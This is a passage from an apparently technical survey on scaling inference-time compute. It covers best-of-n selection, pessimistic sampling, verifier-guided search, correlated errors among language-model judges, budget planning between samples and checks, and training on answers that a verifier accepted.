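The researchers prove that regret does grow as the second term describes in some cases, so the term is not just a weakness of their analysis. They also show that when C is small on average but a few good answers are extremely rare, no choice of n makes best-of-n optimal. Its regret can then be on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best methods achieve ε. Ignoring constants, if ε is 0.001, the regret is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best methods.

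An alternative to best-of-n, *inference-time pessimism*, limits how strongly a high score can favour an answer. It sets a cutoff so that the average excess of the scores over it equals a chosen amount β, with scores below the cutoff counted as zero excess. It then goes through the samples, accepting each with a probability proportional to its excess, and submits the first one accepted. In best-of-n, the number of samples determines both the amount of computation and how much the selection relies on the scores. In inference-time pessimism, β controls that reliance, so we can draw more samples without giving extreme scores more influence.

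Suppose correct answers score 0.5, 99% of wrong answers score 0 and the other 1% score 1. Best-of-n behaves as in the reversal table, because it depends only on the order of the scores. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.19. The pessimistic method accepts every answer that scores 1 and 39% of those that score 0.5, so about 94% of its submissions are correct, and it takes about eight draws on average. However, if β is below 0.0035, the cutoff rises above 0.5 and the method submits only wrong answers. We still need labelled answers to choose β.

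Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using up to 8,192 answers per question. The table shows how much each method raised the accuracy of the small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, compared with a single answer.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
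| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The pessimistic method prevented the loss with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers used the best value of β but did not tune n. They point out that when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal in theory, which probably explains why many of the differences were not statistically significant. In that setting, tuning n may help more than switching to the new method. The researchers expect the new method to have a larger advantage when quality is graded more finely, such as by the soundness of each step in a proof.

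### Peaks and plateaus in earlier experiments

Researchers saw these patterns well before the theory explained them. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose as their verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then began to fall. They suggested that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the standard of quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a smaller model chose among more answers, the large model's score for the chosen answer rose and then declined.

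Brown and colleagues (2024) found instead that the accuracy of the selected answers plateaued. They sampled up to 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They selected answers by majority vote, by the highest reward-model score, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

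A flat average like this can hide accuracy rising on some problems and falling on others. Despite the plateau, a better verifier might also have been able to recognise the correct solutions. When the researchers read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems, over 90% of it was sound, even on problems the model rarely solved.

These peaks and plateaus are specific to the older models and verifiers tested. A stronger reward model could move the peak to a much larger n or remove it, so neither 400 nor 100 is a general limit.

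### When the verifier also guides the search

A verifier can also score unfinished solutions, so that the model continues only the promising ones. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested this in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. At each step, the model wrote eight continuations of every unfinished solution, and the search kept the highest-scoring eighth of all the continuations. They used one kind of verifier that estimated the chance of reaching the right answer, and another that judged whether each step was correct.

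Guided search did better than independent sampling when each produced one solution, but fell behind as the number of solutions grew. With the step-checking verifier on GSM8K, its coverage was over 20 points higher at one solution, but lower at 16 and about 5 points lower at 32. On MATH, independent sampling overtook search guided by the outcome-predicting verifier at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. These comparisons use equal numbers of finished solutions, but search generated about eight times as much text per solution, so it would do worse relative to sampling at equal compute.

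The main cause was that the verifier discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. This accounted for 77–89% of failed searches with the outcome-predicting verifier. The risk grows with the number of steps. If each step keeps at least one workable path 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step search keeps one to the end only 60% of the time. Ordinary best-of-n scores only complete solutions, so the verifier can't discard a correct one partway through.

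Search fell further behind on harder problems, where it should have been most useful. At 32 solutions, using the outcome-predicting verifier lowered DeepSeekMath's coverage by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and 24 on the hardest. The loss grew to 33 points when the training data did not include problems of that difficulty. Choosing partial solutions partly at random, while favouring high scores, made the search less likely to discard all the workable ones. Yu and colleagues measured coverage throughout, so their results don't show how often a verifier would have picked the right solution from those that remained.

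### Setting n from labelled answers

1. Choose the largest n worth considering, and draw at least ten times that many answers to each held-out question.
2. Score all the answers, then label the highest-scoring ones. For n = 100, labelling the top 5% for each question is enough, because the winner almost always comes from there. Smaller values of n need labels further down.
3. For each question, calculate the accuracy at several values of n and average the results over questions.
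4. Choose the smallest n whose accuracy is close to the best, then measure its accuracy on questions that played no part in the choice.
5. Read the wrong answers that win at the largest n. If many share the same fault, the verifier has a blind spot that more samples will expose.

For the third step, Iyengar gives a formula for scores sorted into ranges. If a share R of answers falls in or below a range, and a share R′ falls below it, the highest-scoring of n answers comes from that range with probability Rⁿ − R′ⁿ. We multiply this by the share of answers in the range that are correct, then add the results for all ranges to get the probability that the submitted answer is correct. The table shows an example with 1,000 labelled answers to one question, 300 of them correct.

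| Score range | Correct answers | Winners from this range, n = 10 | Winners from this range, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 4 of 10 | 10% | 63% |
| Next 9% | 72 of 90 | 56% | 37% |
| Next 40% | 160 of 400 | 35% | under 0.01% |
| Bottom 50% | 64 of 500 | 0.1% | 0% |

Accuracy is 62% at n = 10, peaks at 68% at n = 25, then falls to 55% at n = 100 and approaches 40% as n grows further. The estimate for n = 100 is weak because it depends mostly on the ten answers in the top score range. Four of those ten are correct, which gives a 95% interval of 12% to 74% for accuracy in that range, so accuracy at n = 100 could be anywhere from 37% to 76%. At n = 10, the same uncertainty gives a range of only 60% to 65%.

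We can avoid the fall by treating all scores in the top 10% as tied and choosing among them at random. Of those 100 answers, 76 are correct, so accuracy reaches 73% at n = 25 and 76% at n = 100, and doesn't decline after that. In general, we can merge neighbouring score ranges until the share of correct answers never falls as the score rises. This makes the ROC curve concave, so Dorner and colleagues' proof applies. The same ranges have to work on new questions, which is another reason to set aside some labelled questions.

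Pooling questions can mislead here, as it does with T and F. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 with all attempts pooled, but 0.75 within individual issues. The pooled figure was higher because easier issues also had higher average scores.

We should also avoid using the formula to predict accuracy well beyond the labelled sample. Iyengar used two to six attempts per issue to forecast the result of choosing among up to 16. The formula was off by 3.3 points on average, even after an adjustment for differences between issues, while extending the observed trend with a power law was off by 1.6. A different assumption about the highest scores changed a 5-point overestimate into a 7-point underestimate. The power law was more accurate over this short range, but it would also have missed a later reversal, so we should not use a larger n than we have tested.

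## Dividing a budget between samples, checks and a better verifier

A fixed budget can go toward more answers, more checks of each answer, or a more accurate verifier. More answers help until success nears the precision ceiling. After that, only a lower ratio of F to T can raise success on a given task. Repeated checks lower the ratio when the verifier's errors are random, but they can raise it when the verifier accepts some wrong answers more than half the time.

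### What each option changes

More draws make the verifier more likely to accept at least one answer, but they don't change the precision on a single task. A stricter threshold lowers both T and F, which usually raises precision but leaves fewer accepted answers. Extra checks can also raise precision, but they use money that could have bought more draws.

Suppose p = 0.1, and writing an answer and checking it each use one unit of the budget. The verifier has T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, or T = 0.6 and F = 0.02 with a stricter threshold. We can also add a second verifier with the same error rates and submit an answer only if both accept it.

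| Use of the budget | Ceiling | Success with 12 units | Success with 120 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check per answer | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| One check, stricter threshold | 77% | 30% | 76% |
| Majority of three checks, independent errors | 79% | 26% | 78% |
| Majority of three checks, same verdict each time | 50% | 22% | 50% |
| Second verifier, independent errors | 90% | 28% | 88% |
| Second verifier, same errors as the first | 50% | 27% | 50% |

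With 12 units, a single check at the ordinary threshold works best because the budget covers six answers and we will probably accept one. With 120 units, more samples no longer improve that approach, and every option that removes errors does much better. Adding checks that repeat the same errors doesn't help at either budget.

The second verifier only needs to check the answers that the first one accepts, here 18% of the total. This cuts the average budget used per answer from 3 units to 2.18. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies a related case, in which answers are ranked by a score that uses little of the budget, while each call to an exact verifier, such as a set of hidden tests, uses much more. At each step, the method either verifies an existing answer or generates another, and how well the scores predict correctness is not known in advance.

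### When a majority vote lowers the ceiling

Suppose a language-model judge checks each answer k times, and we accept an answer if more than half of its checks pass. Each answer has its own probability q of passing a check. As k grows, we end up accepting every answer with q above one half and rejecting every answer with q below it.

If the errors are random, q is T for every correct answer and F for every wrong one. If T is above one half and F is below it, enough votes will remove all the errors. If the judge always gives an answer the same verdict, q is either 0 or 1 and voting changes nothing. Voting does harm when some wrong answers pass most checks but not all.

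The precision ceiling depends on the verifier only through F/T. If Tₖ and Fₖ are the rates for a majority of k checks, Iyengar shows that k checks give a lower ceiling than one check exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

In other words, the vote must inflate false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

For example, suppose 40% of wrong answers each pass the judge's check 70% of the time and the rest never pass, while every correct answer passes 90% of the time. One check has F = 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and T = 0.9. With unlimited votes, F rises to 0.4 and T to 1, so false acceptances grow by a factor of 1.43 and true acceptances by only 1.11. The table shows the ceilings for p = 0.3.

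| Rule for accepting an answer | T | F | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.90 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Majority of 3 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 57% |
| Majority of 9 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 54% |
| Majority of unlimited checks | 1 | 0.40 | 52% |
| All of 5 | 0.59 | 0.067 | 79% |
| All of 10 | 0.35 | 0.011 | 93% |

The ceiling can rise even when F rises. If correct answers passed only 60% of the time, unlimited votes would raise T by a factor of 1.67 and the ceiling from 48% to 52%.

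The last two rows use the same judge but require an answer to pass every check. This raises the ceiling because correct answers pass each extra check more often than wrong ones do. It also rejects more correct answers, so we need more draws, and it can't remove wrong answers that pass every time.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that majority voting was nearly useless for judging written proofs, while rules that count a single detected error against a proof kept improving with more checks. A check of a flawed proof often misses the flaw, so a majority vote can overrule the few checks that find it.

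Iyengar tested the condition on stored verdicts from eight language-model judges, treating each check as a call to a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, replacing one check with a majority vote of nine multiplied F by 1.052 and T by 1.026, so the pooled rates met the condition. The ceiling fell on 61% of tasks, but its average stayed at about 72%, and measured success changed by at most 0.3 points. The extra checks therefore wasted compute more than they did harm. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

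On GPQA, nine checks reduced F by 25% and increased T by 7%. The ceiling rose on 86% of tasks, and its average rose from 57% to 64%. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 answers per task and by 4.8 points with 64. As in the table of budgets, better checking helped more when there were more answers to choose from. These comparisons hold the number of answers fixed, so they don't account for the compute used by the extra checks.

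### Judges that share mistakes

Using several different judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. If the errors of k judges have an average pairwise correlation r, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. Five judges already provided 1.96, and no number of judges with this correlation could provide more than 1/r, or about 2.6.

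The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous questions, but the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

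The obvious remedies didn't help much. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason first increased it. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Finding the best single judge requires labels, but Kohli's results suggest that labels may be a better use of the budget than more judges.

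Newer and more accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Ten votes from five smaller open models, each used with two prompts, were worth about 3.5.

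More independent votes don't always make a panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined five small models with six frontier ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate one tested.

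A verifier works best when it comes from a different family than the answering model. Lu and colleagues also found that more accurate models were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Two verifiers from different families may still make the same mistakes, so we have to measure how often both accept the same wrong answer.

An average correlation can also hide a check's value on a few questions. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) makes this point about checks that don't use a language model, which can matter most when a vote is close. It cites a system by Akinfaderin and Diallo that runs a symbolic logic solver only when five models split 3–2, which takes much less compute than running the solver on every question.

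### A planner fitted to a labelled pilot

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, chooses between samples, models and checks using a labelled pilot like the one described earlier. From the pilot it estimates

- how the base rate varies between tasks for each model,
- how often different models fail on the same tasks,
- the verifier's T and F, and in one version how they vary between tasks,
- how strongly repeated checks of the same answer agree.

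The planner then goes through a list of configurations. Each specifies one or two models, the share of answers from each, and either the number of checks per answer (1, 3, 5 or 9) or an acceptance threshold. If each answer uses c of the budget and each check uses v, a budget B covers B/(c + kv) answers with k checks each. SPLIT uses the success formula, extended to cover mixtures of models, to predict how well each configuration will do, and picks the one with the highest predicted success.

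Iyengar fitted the planner on half of each benchmark's tasks and tested its choices on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each method lost compared with the best configuration in hindsight, averaged over budgets.

| Setting | SPLIT | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | Strongest model: 12.35 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | Strongest model: 0.94; most accurate per unit of cost: 3.74 |
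| MATH-500, language-model judges | 0.06 | One check: 0.10; nine checks: 1.69 |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | One check: 2.58; nine checks: 3.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified, choice of threshold | 0.33 | Threshold of 0.5: 2.62; no verifier: 3.58 |

SPLIT lost between 0.02 and 0.8 points across all settings, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model failed on MATH because, at small budgets, a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded the whole budget. With a budget of four units, SPLIT instead drew three answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. On SWE-bench Verified, it used no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. Nine checks were too many even on GPQA, where they had raised the ceiling, because each check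 used as much of the budget as an answer.

SPLIT also overestimates the value of a second model less than assuming independent failures does. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their base rates. If their failures were independent, mixing them would have added 5 points. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4 points, and the actual gain was 1.6.

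The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the configurations. On MATH, its worst forecast at each budget was off by 11 points on average, but its choices lost only half a point because most of the error affected all configurations alike.

Several results are weaker than they look in the table. The 0.33 on SWE-bench Verified comes from the version of SPLIT that lets T and F vary between tasks. With pooled rates, SPLIT lost 2.36 points, only slightly better than a fixed threshold, and it lost 0.56 when the choice between the two versions was automatic. On CodeContests with the public tests, SPLIT's lead over always using the strongest model was not statistically significant. When Iyengar changed the prices so that one model was the best choice at every budget, the rule that picked that model beat SPLIT by about half a point.

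SPLIT also fails when the pilot doesn't resemble the real task. In a test on 175 coding agents, small pilots drawn from the oldest agents led to forecasts far too low for the newer ones. SPLIT assumes that answers to a task are independent, so near-duplicate answers could skew its forecasts. The budgets in these tests also appear to exclude the pilot, so SPLIT is most useful for a large or repeated job.

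### Spreading attempts across questions

When many questions share one budget, we also have to decide which question gets the next attempt. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares Reset-and-Discard with working on each question until the verifier accepts an answer. Reset-and-Discard makes one attempt at every open question, removes those with an accepted answer, and repeats.

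The proof that Reset-and-Discard does at least as well at every budget assumes that J is positive and that T and F are the same for every question. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved with simulated verifier errors, counting only accepted answers that were correct.

| False positive and false negative rates | One at a time, 1 attempt per problem on average | Reset-and-Discard, 1 attempt | One at a time, 5 attempts | Reset-and-Discard, 5 attempts |
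|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% each | 9.3% | 63.7% | 39.8% | 88.4% |
| 2% each | 15.5% | 62.3% | 67.7% | 86.8% |
| 8% each | 25.5% | 58.9% | 81.3% | 81.5% |

Verifier errors made the one-at-a-time policy look better. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer to a problem the policy can't solve, the policy submits that answer and moves on, so it reaches easier problems sooner. With error rates of 8%, both policies had nearly reached the same ceiling after five attempts per problem. At that point, the order of the attempts hardly matters, and only a better verifier can improve the results.

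Bae uses the same round-by-round policy as a baseline and tries to beat it using a related model's past results on the same questions. The method, Thompson Sampling, keeps a range of plausible base rates for each question. Before each attempt, it draws one value at random from every range and chooses the question with the highest value. With a perfect verifier and 16 attempts per question, this raised the share of MATH problems that the small model Pythia-1.4B solved from 14% to about 27%. Without the past results, it did no better than the baseline.

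False acceptances, unlike false negatives, quickly removed this advantage. In a separate run for the same model, the gain fell from 11.1 points with no errors to 6.7 at F = 2% and 0.6 at F = 5%. At F = 5%, a question the model can't solve has a 56% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted within 16 attempts. Questions then leave the pool so fast that both policies run out of questions before spending the budget.

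Bae's analysis suggests multiplying F by the number of attempts per question. Pythia-1.4B lost about half of the possible gain when this product reached 0.25, which at 16 attempts means an F of 1.6%. The product at which this happens varies with the mix of questions. If the base rates are known and T and F are the same for every question, verifier errors don't change the best order of questions, so reordering them can't make up for false acceptances.

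Learned reward models often failed this test on hard questions. On hard MATH-500 problems, the best one kept 1.1 to 1.7 of a possible 2.5 points. On hard GPQA questions, no policy using the tested reward models solved more than about 1%, whereas taking turns with a perfect verifier solved 23%.

Whatever the policy, answers accepted after many failures deserve the most careful checks, so a budget that covers only a few expensive checks is well spent on them. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined accepted answers, and the share they found wrong rose with the number of attempts a question had needed. Language-model judges underestimated this share.

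### Deciding what to pay for

The most useful comparison is between measured success and the ceiling. If success on one task has reached a fraction r of the ceiling, doubling the number of draws raises that fraction to 1 − (1 − r)². Doubling therefore adds 0.25 when r is 0.5, but only 0.09 when r is 0.9.

Suppose 10% of samples are correct (p = 0.1), and the verifier accepts 90% of correct samples (T = 0.9) and 10% of incorrect ones (F = 0.1). Three draws then give a 22% success rate, and more draws can raise it to at most 50%. Doubling the draws to six would add 12 points, while eliminating false positives would add only 2. At 60 draws, doubling would add almost nothing, while eliminating false positives would raise success from 50% to almost 100%.

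1. Use a labelled pilot to estimate success at the current number of draws and the ceiling for each task, then average each over the tasks.
2. If success is far below the ceiling, buy more samples. When tasks share a budget, stop at the first accepted answer and make one attempt at each open task per round.
3. If success is above about 90% of the ceiling, compare the ceiling with coverage at a large number of samples. If coverage is much higher, the verifier is the main limit. If coverage is also low and has stopped rising, use a stronger model.
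4. To improve the verifier, try a stricter threshold first, since it needs no extra checks. Then check a sample of correct and wrong answers several times each. If the wrong ones pass only some of the time, compare Fₖ/F₁ with Tₖ/T₁ for a majority vote, and also try requiring every check to pass.
5. If the same wrong answers pass every time, pay for a different source of evidence, such as more unit tests or a reference answer. Before adding a second judge, measure how many of these wrong answers it rejects.
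6. Compare the remaining options at equal total cost on tasks that played no part in the choice, and repeat the comparison when the budget or the answering model changes.

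## Training once on the answers that passed

A filtered dataset can be much purer than the model's raw output and still improve the model very little. Submitting a wrong answer causes one error, but the effect of training on a wrong answer depends on what the model learns from it. Isolated mistakes may average out over many examples, but the model can learn to repeat a mistake that follows a pattern. If most of the wrong programs that pass the tests for problem 58 end by converting the sorted list to a set, training on them teaches the model to do that. Filtering also leaves fewer examples, and most of them come from questions the model could already answer.

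### The condition that most labels are correct

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved when training on filtered data succeeds in a simple classification task with two equally common classes. A generator labels the inputs with error rate e, which is 1 − p in our notation (the paper uses p for the error rate). A verifier keeps each correct label with probability T and each wrong one with probability F, and a new linear classifier learns only from the kept examples.

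With unlimited data, the result depends only on whether e is below the *breakdown point*,

e* = 1 / (1 + F/T) = T / (T + F).

Below this point, the new classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on every input, but above it, it learns the two classes in reverse and so disagrees on every input.

The condition e < T/(T + F) is the same as (1 − e)T > eF, which means that the share of all examples that are correct and kept is larger than the share that are wrong and kept. So the theorem requires more than half of the kept labels to be correct. Without a filter, the generator must be right more than half the time, but with a perfect verifier it only needs to be right sometimes.

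This requirement is stricter than T > F, which is enough for filtering to raise the share of correct answers. Suppose p = 0.05, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1. Out of 1,000 labels, the verifier keeps 45 correct and 95 wrong. Precision is 32%, more than six times the base rate, but the theorem still predicts total failure because e is 0.95, above the breakdown point of 0.9. Training would succeed only if F were below 0.047.

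### Why scattered errors may be less harmful

The change from total success to total failure is so sharp because the data are unlimited. If 51% of 1,000 kept labels are correct on average, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 20 on average, and the standard deviation of that difference is about 32, so the chance that wrong labels are in the majority is roughly one in four. With 100,000 labels, the average difference is 2,000 and its standard deviation is about 316, so correct labels are practically always in the majority.

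The more important assumption is that there are only two classes, so each input has only one possible wrong label. If a two-class generator is right 5% of the time, reversing its labels would make it right 95% of the time. This doesn't work for a language model that solves 5% of hard problems, because it can be wrong in many different ways.

If the verifier accepts 45 correct and 95 wrong answers to a question, the effect of training on them depends on how the model learns and how varied the wrong answers are.

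| What the model learns | Wrong answers | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| To give each answer as often as it appears | Any mix | 32% |
| To give the most common answer | All the same | 0% |
| To give the most common answer | Spread evenly over ten answers | 100% |

If the model learns the most common answer, the correct one only has to outnumber each wrong answer separately. This suggests that the correct answer doesn't need a majority when errors are scattered, though it isn't a theorem about language models. A blind spot in the verifier makes the condition harder to meet, because the verifier accepts many copies of the same mistake.

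One experiment by Feng and colleagues supports the weaker condition. They trained a small transformer, the generator, to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices (five numbers that characterise a matrix) and counted predictions within 1% as correct. The generator was right about 20% of the time. They then kept all of its correct predictions and a chosen fraction of the wrong ones, and trained new models on up to 10 million of these examples. With no filter, the new model was worse than the generator, despite training on 50 times as many examples. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled.

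The new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to an F of 0.54. At a base rate of 20%, that gives a precision of about 32%, so the new model improved on the generator even though about two thirds of its training examples were wrong. The paper describes 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, but that rate was about 0.8. Since 67% of all predictions fell within 2% of the truth, many of the wrong ones were near misses, and such errors can partly cancel out.

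More data doesn't remove errors that follow a pattern. In simulations of the two-class task with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 examples gave better results than training on more. The verifier was a slightly wrong linear classifier, so with more data the new model probably learned the verifier's mistakes.

The breakdown point depends only on T/F, so it ranks verifiers in the same order as the odds multiplier. In a test on news summaries written by Llama-2, training on the summaries that Llama-3 selected worked no better than training on a random selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. Training on Llama-2's own selection worked better. The breakdown points, which the researchers adapted to graded similarity scores, matched this order. We can therefore use a labelled sample to compare verifiers before training on their selections.

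### How filtering shrinks and skews the data

Stricter filtering can do harm even if the verifier measures every error exactly. Sheen and Zhou (2026) prove this for linear regression in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*. They fit a model with d coefficients to n real examples, so its typical prediction error is about √(d/n). The model then answers m new questions with random noise added, and the verifier accepts answers within a tolerance δ of the true value. They refit the model to the accepted answers. The noise is similar to sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much a language model's answers vary.

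If the noise is large compared with the model's starting error, it cancels that error in some answers and brings them near the truth. Training on these answers corrects the model. When the noise size σ is well above the tolerance δ, refitting every coefficient multiplies the inherited part of the squared error by roughly (δ/σ)⁴, so halving δ cuts that part by a factor of about 16.

If the noise is small, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already answered accurately. These answers carry little information about the model's mistakes, so the error stays near its starting level however strict the check is. The same would happen to a language model that always gave the same answer to each question, since training on its accepted answers would only repeat what it already does.

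Too much noise also raises the error. In simulations with 20 coefficients, 2,000 real examples and 3 million generated answers, an intermediate amount of noise worked best.

Tighter checking can raise the error when we update only some of the coefficients, as many fine-tuning methods do to save memory. The errors in the frozen coefficients remain and act as extra noise in the accepted examples, and a tighter tolerance leaves fewer examples to average out this noise. The table summarises the four cases that Sheen and Zhou analyse. For partial updates, the table omits the error that comes directly from the frozen coefficients.

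| Tolerance and noise | Updating all coefficients | Updating some coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance above the starting error | Error falls if the tolerance is well below the noise | Same |
| Tolerance below the starting error, noise above it | Error keeps falling as the tolerance tightens | Error falls, then rises |
| Both below the starting error, noise above the tolerance | Smaller improvement | Little improvement |
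| Both below the starting error, noise below the tolerance | Little improvement | Little improvement |

In the second case, the best tolerance for a partial update is roughly √((d − s)/n), where s is the number of coefficients updated. Updating 10 of 20 coefficients with n = 2,000 gives about 0.07, slightly below the starting error of 0.1. These numbers don't transfer to language models, but the analysis shows that we can't judge a filter only by the accuracy of what it keeps.

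### Comparing false positives with false negatives

The experiment in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, mentioned earlier, is the cleanest test of the two kinds of error. Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B on 300 solutions to introductory programming problems from the APPS collection. They then sampled 48 programs from this model for each training problem and counted a program as correct if it passed all of the problem's hidden tests.

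The researchers built six datasets of 944 examples each from these programs. Every dataset had the same number of programs for each problem, so the datasets differed only in the simulated verifier's errors. They trained on each dataset eight times with different random seeds. The table gives the change in first-attempt accuracy on new problems, compared with training on correct programs chosen from the full set.

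| Simulated verifier error | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A quarter of each problem's correct programs hidden | −0.15 |
| Half hidden | +0.16 |
| Three quarters hidden | −0.03 |
| A quarter of the examples replaced with wrong programs | −1.58 |
| A 25% error budget split evenly between the two kinds | −0.87 |

The 95% interval for hiding three quarters of the correct programs is −0.74 to +0.63 points, and for wrong programs it is −2.23 to −0.95. The mixed dataset led to a 0.87-point drop. Half of the 1.58-point loss from wrong programs would be 0.79, so the false positives alone explain nearly all of that drop.

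The costs differ because the dataset has a fixed size. When the verifier rejects a correct program, another correct program for the same problem takes its place, and the two are nearly interchangeable as examples. When it accepts a wrong program, that program takes the place of a correct one. (This result doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which also trains on rejected answers.)

A repeat of the experiment tested whether the wrong programs did harm or only took the place of correct ones. A model trained on 708 correct and 236 wrong programs scored 2.17 points below one trained on the clean dataset. Deleting the wrong programs narrowed the gap to 0.91 points, even though it left fewer examples and a quarter fewer training steps. Replacing them with copies of correct programs, which brought the total back to 944, closed the gap.

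Outside this experiment, false negatives can also leave a problem with no examples. The table shows the chance that a problem gets at least one example from 48 draws, first with T = 0.9 and then with three quarters of those acceptances lost. Both cases use the success formula with F = 0.

| Base rate | T = 0.9 | T = 0.225 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 89% |
| 0.02 | 58% | 19% |

A verifier that rejects most correct answers does little harm on questions the model often solves, but it removes most of the hard questions from the dataset. Sampling more answers per question can restore them.

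### How the gain changes with precision

Zhou and colleagues also varied precision alone, using 1,300 generated programs per dataset, 23 training seeds and 470 new problems.

| Share of programs that are correct | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain is close to 7.39 times the precision, with no sudden change at 50%. A dataset in which three quarters of the generated programs were wrong still improved the model, contrary to what the two-class theorem would predict. Each dataset also contained a fixed set of reference solutions, which probably helped. But if these were the 300 solutions from the initial training, still only about 39% of all the examples were correct.

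The proportional rule may not hold for a real verifier's mistakes. In these experiments, the researchers inserted the wrong programs, which were valid Python that failed at least one test. A real verifier tends to accept particular kinds of wrong program, which could be more or less harmful than the inserted ones.

When a model is trained on wrong programs, the kind of mistake matters. Training on wrong programs that passed at least half of the tests raised accuracy by 2.11 points, apparently because they contained enough correct code to be useful. Training on wrong programs chosen only for valid syntax left first-attempt accuracy unchanged and lowered coverage at eight attempts by 3.16 points.

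Drawing more samples helped only with a strict filter. With the dataset size fixed at 900, going from 8 to 32 samples per problem added 1.62 points when programs had to pass every test. With the filter that accepted only partly correct programs, the gain was 0.31 points, indistinguishable from zero. The strict filter with 8 samples per problem beat the weaker filter with 32 by 1.78 points.

The paper found a similar effect in a second task, in which Qwen3-14B wrote complete video game projects. A strict verifier accepted a project only if it launched without errors, while a lenient one accepted 887 of 888 projects. After one round of training on 67 accepted projects, the share of clean launches on new types of game rose from 8.8% to 13.6% with the strict verifier but was 8.6% with the lenient one. Only 13 of the lenient verifier's 67 projects launched cleanly. Training on just eight projects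 that passed the strict check raised the share to 11.3%.

### Hard questions bring in more wrong answers

When a hard question is sampled many times to get it into the dataset, the answers accepted late are the least reliable. *Mining or Synthesis?* measured this with Qwen3-8B, which answered mathematics questions up to eight times each. The researchers grouped the questions by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. In the later groups, every attempt before the first accepted answer had been rejected. Three people with mathematics PhDs checked 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group each answer came from. Two language-model judges checked 1,000 per group.

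| Attempts needed | Wrong, by human graders | Wrong, by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong, by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

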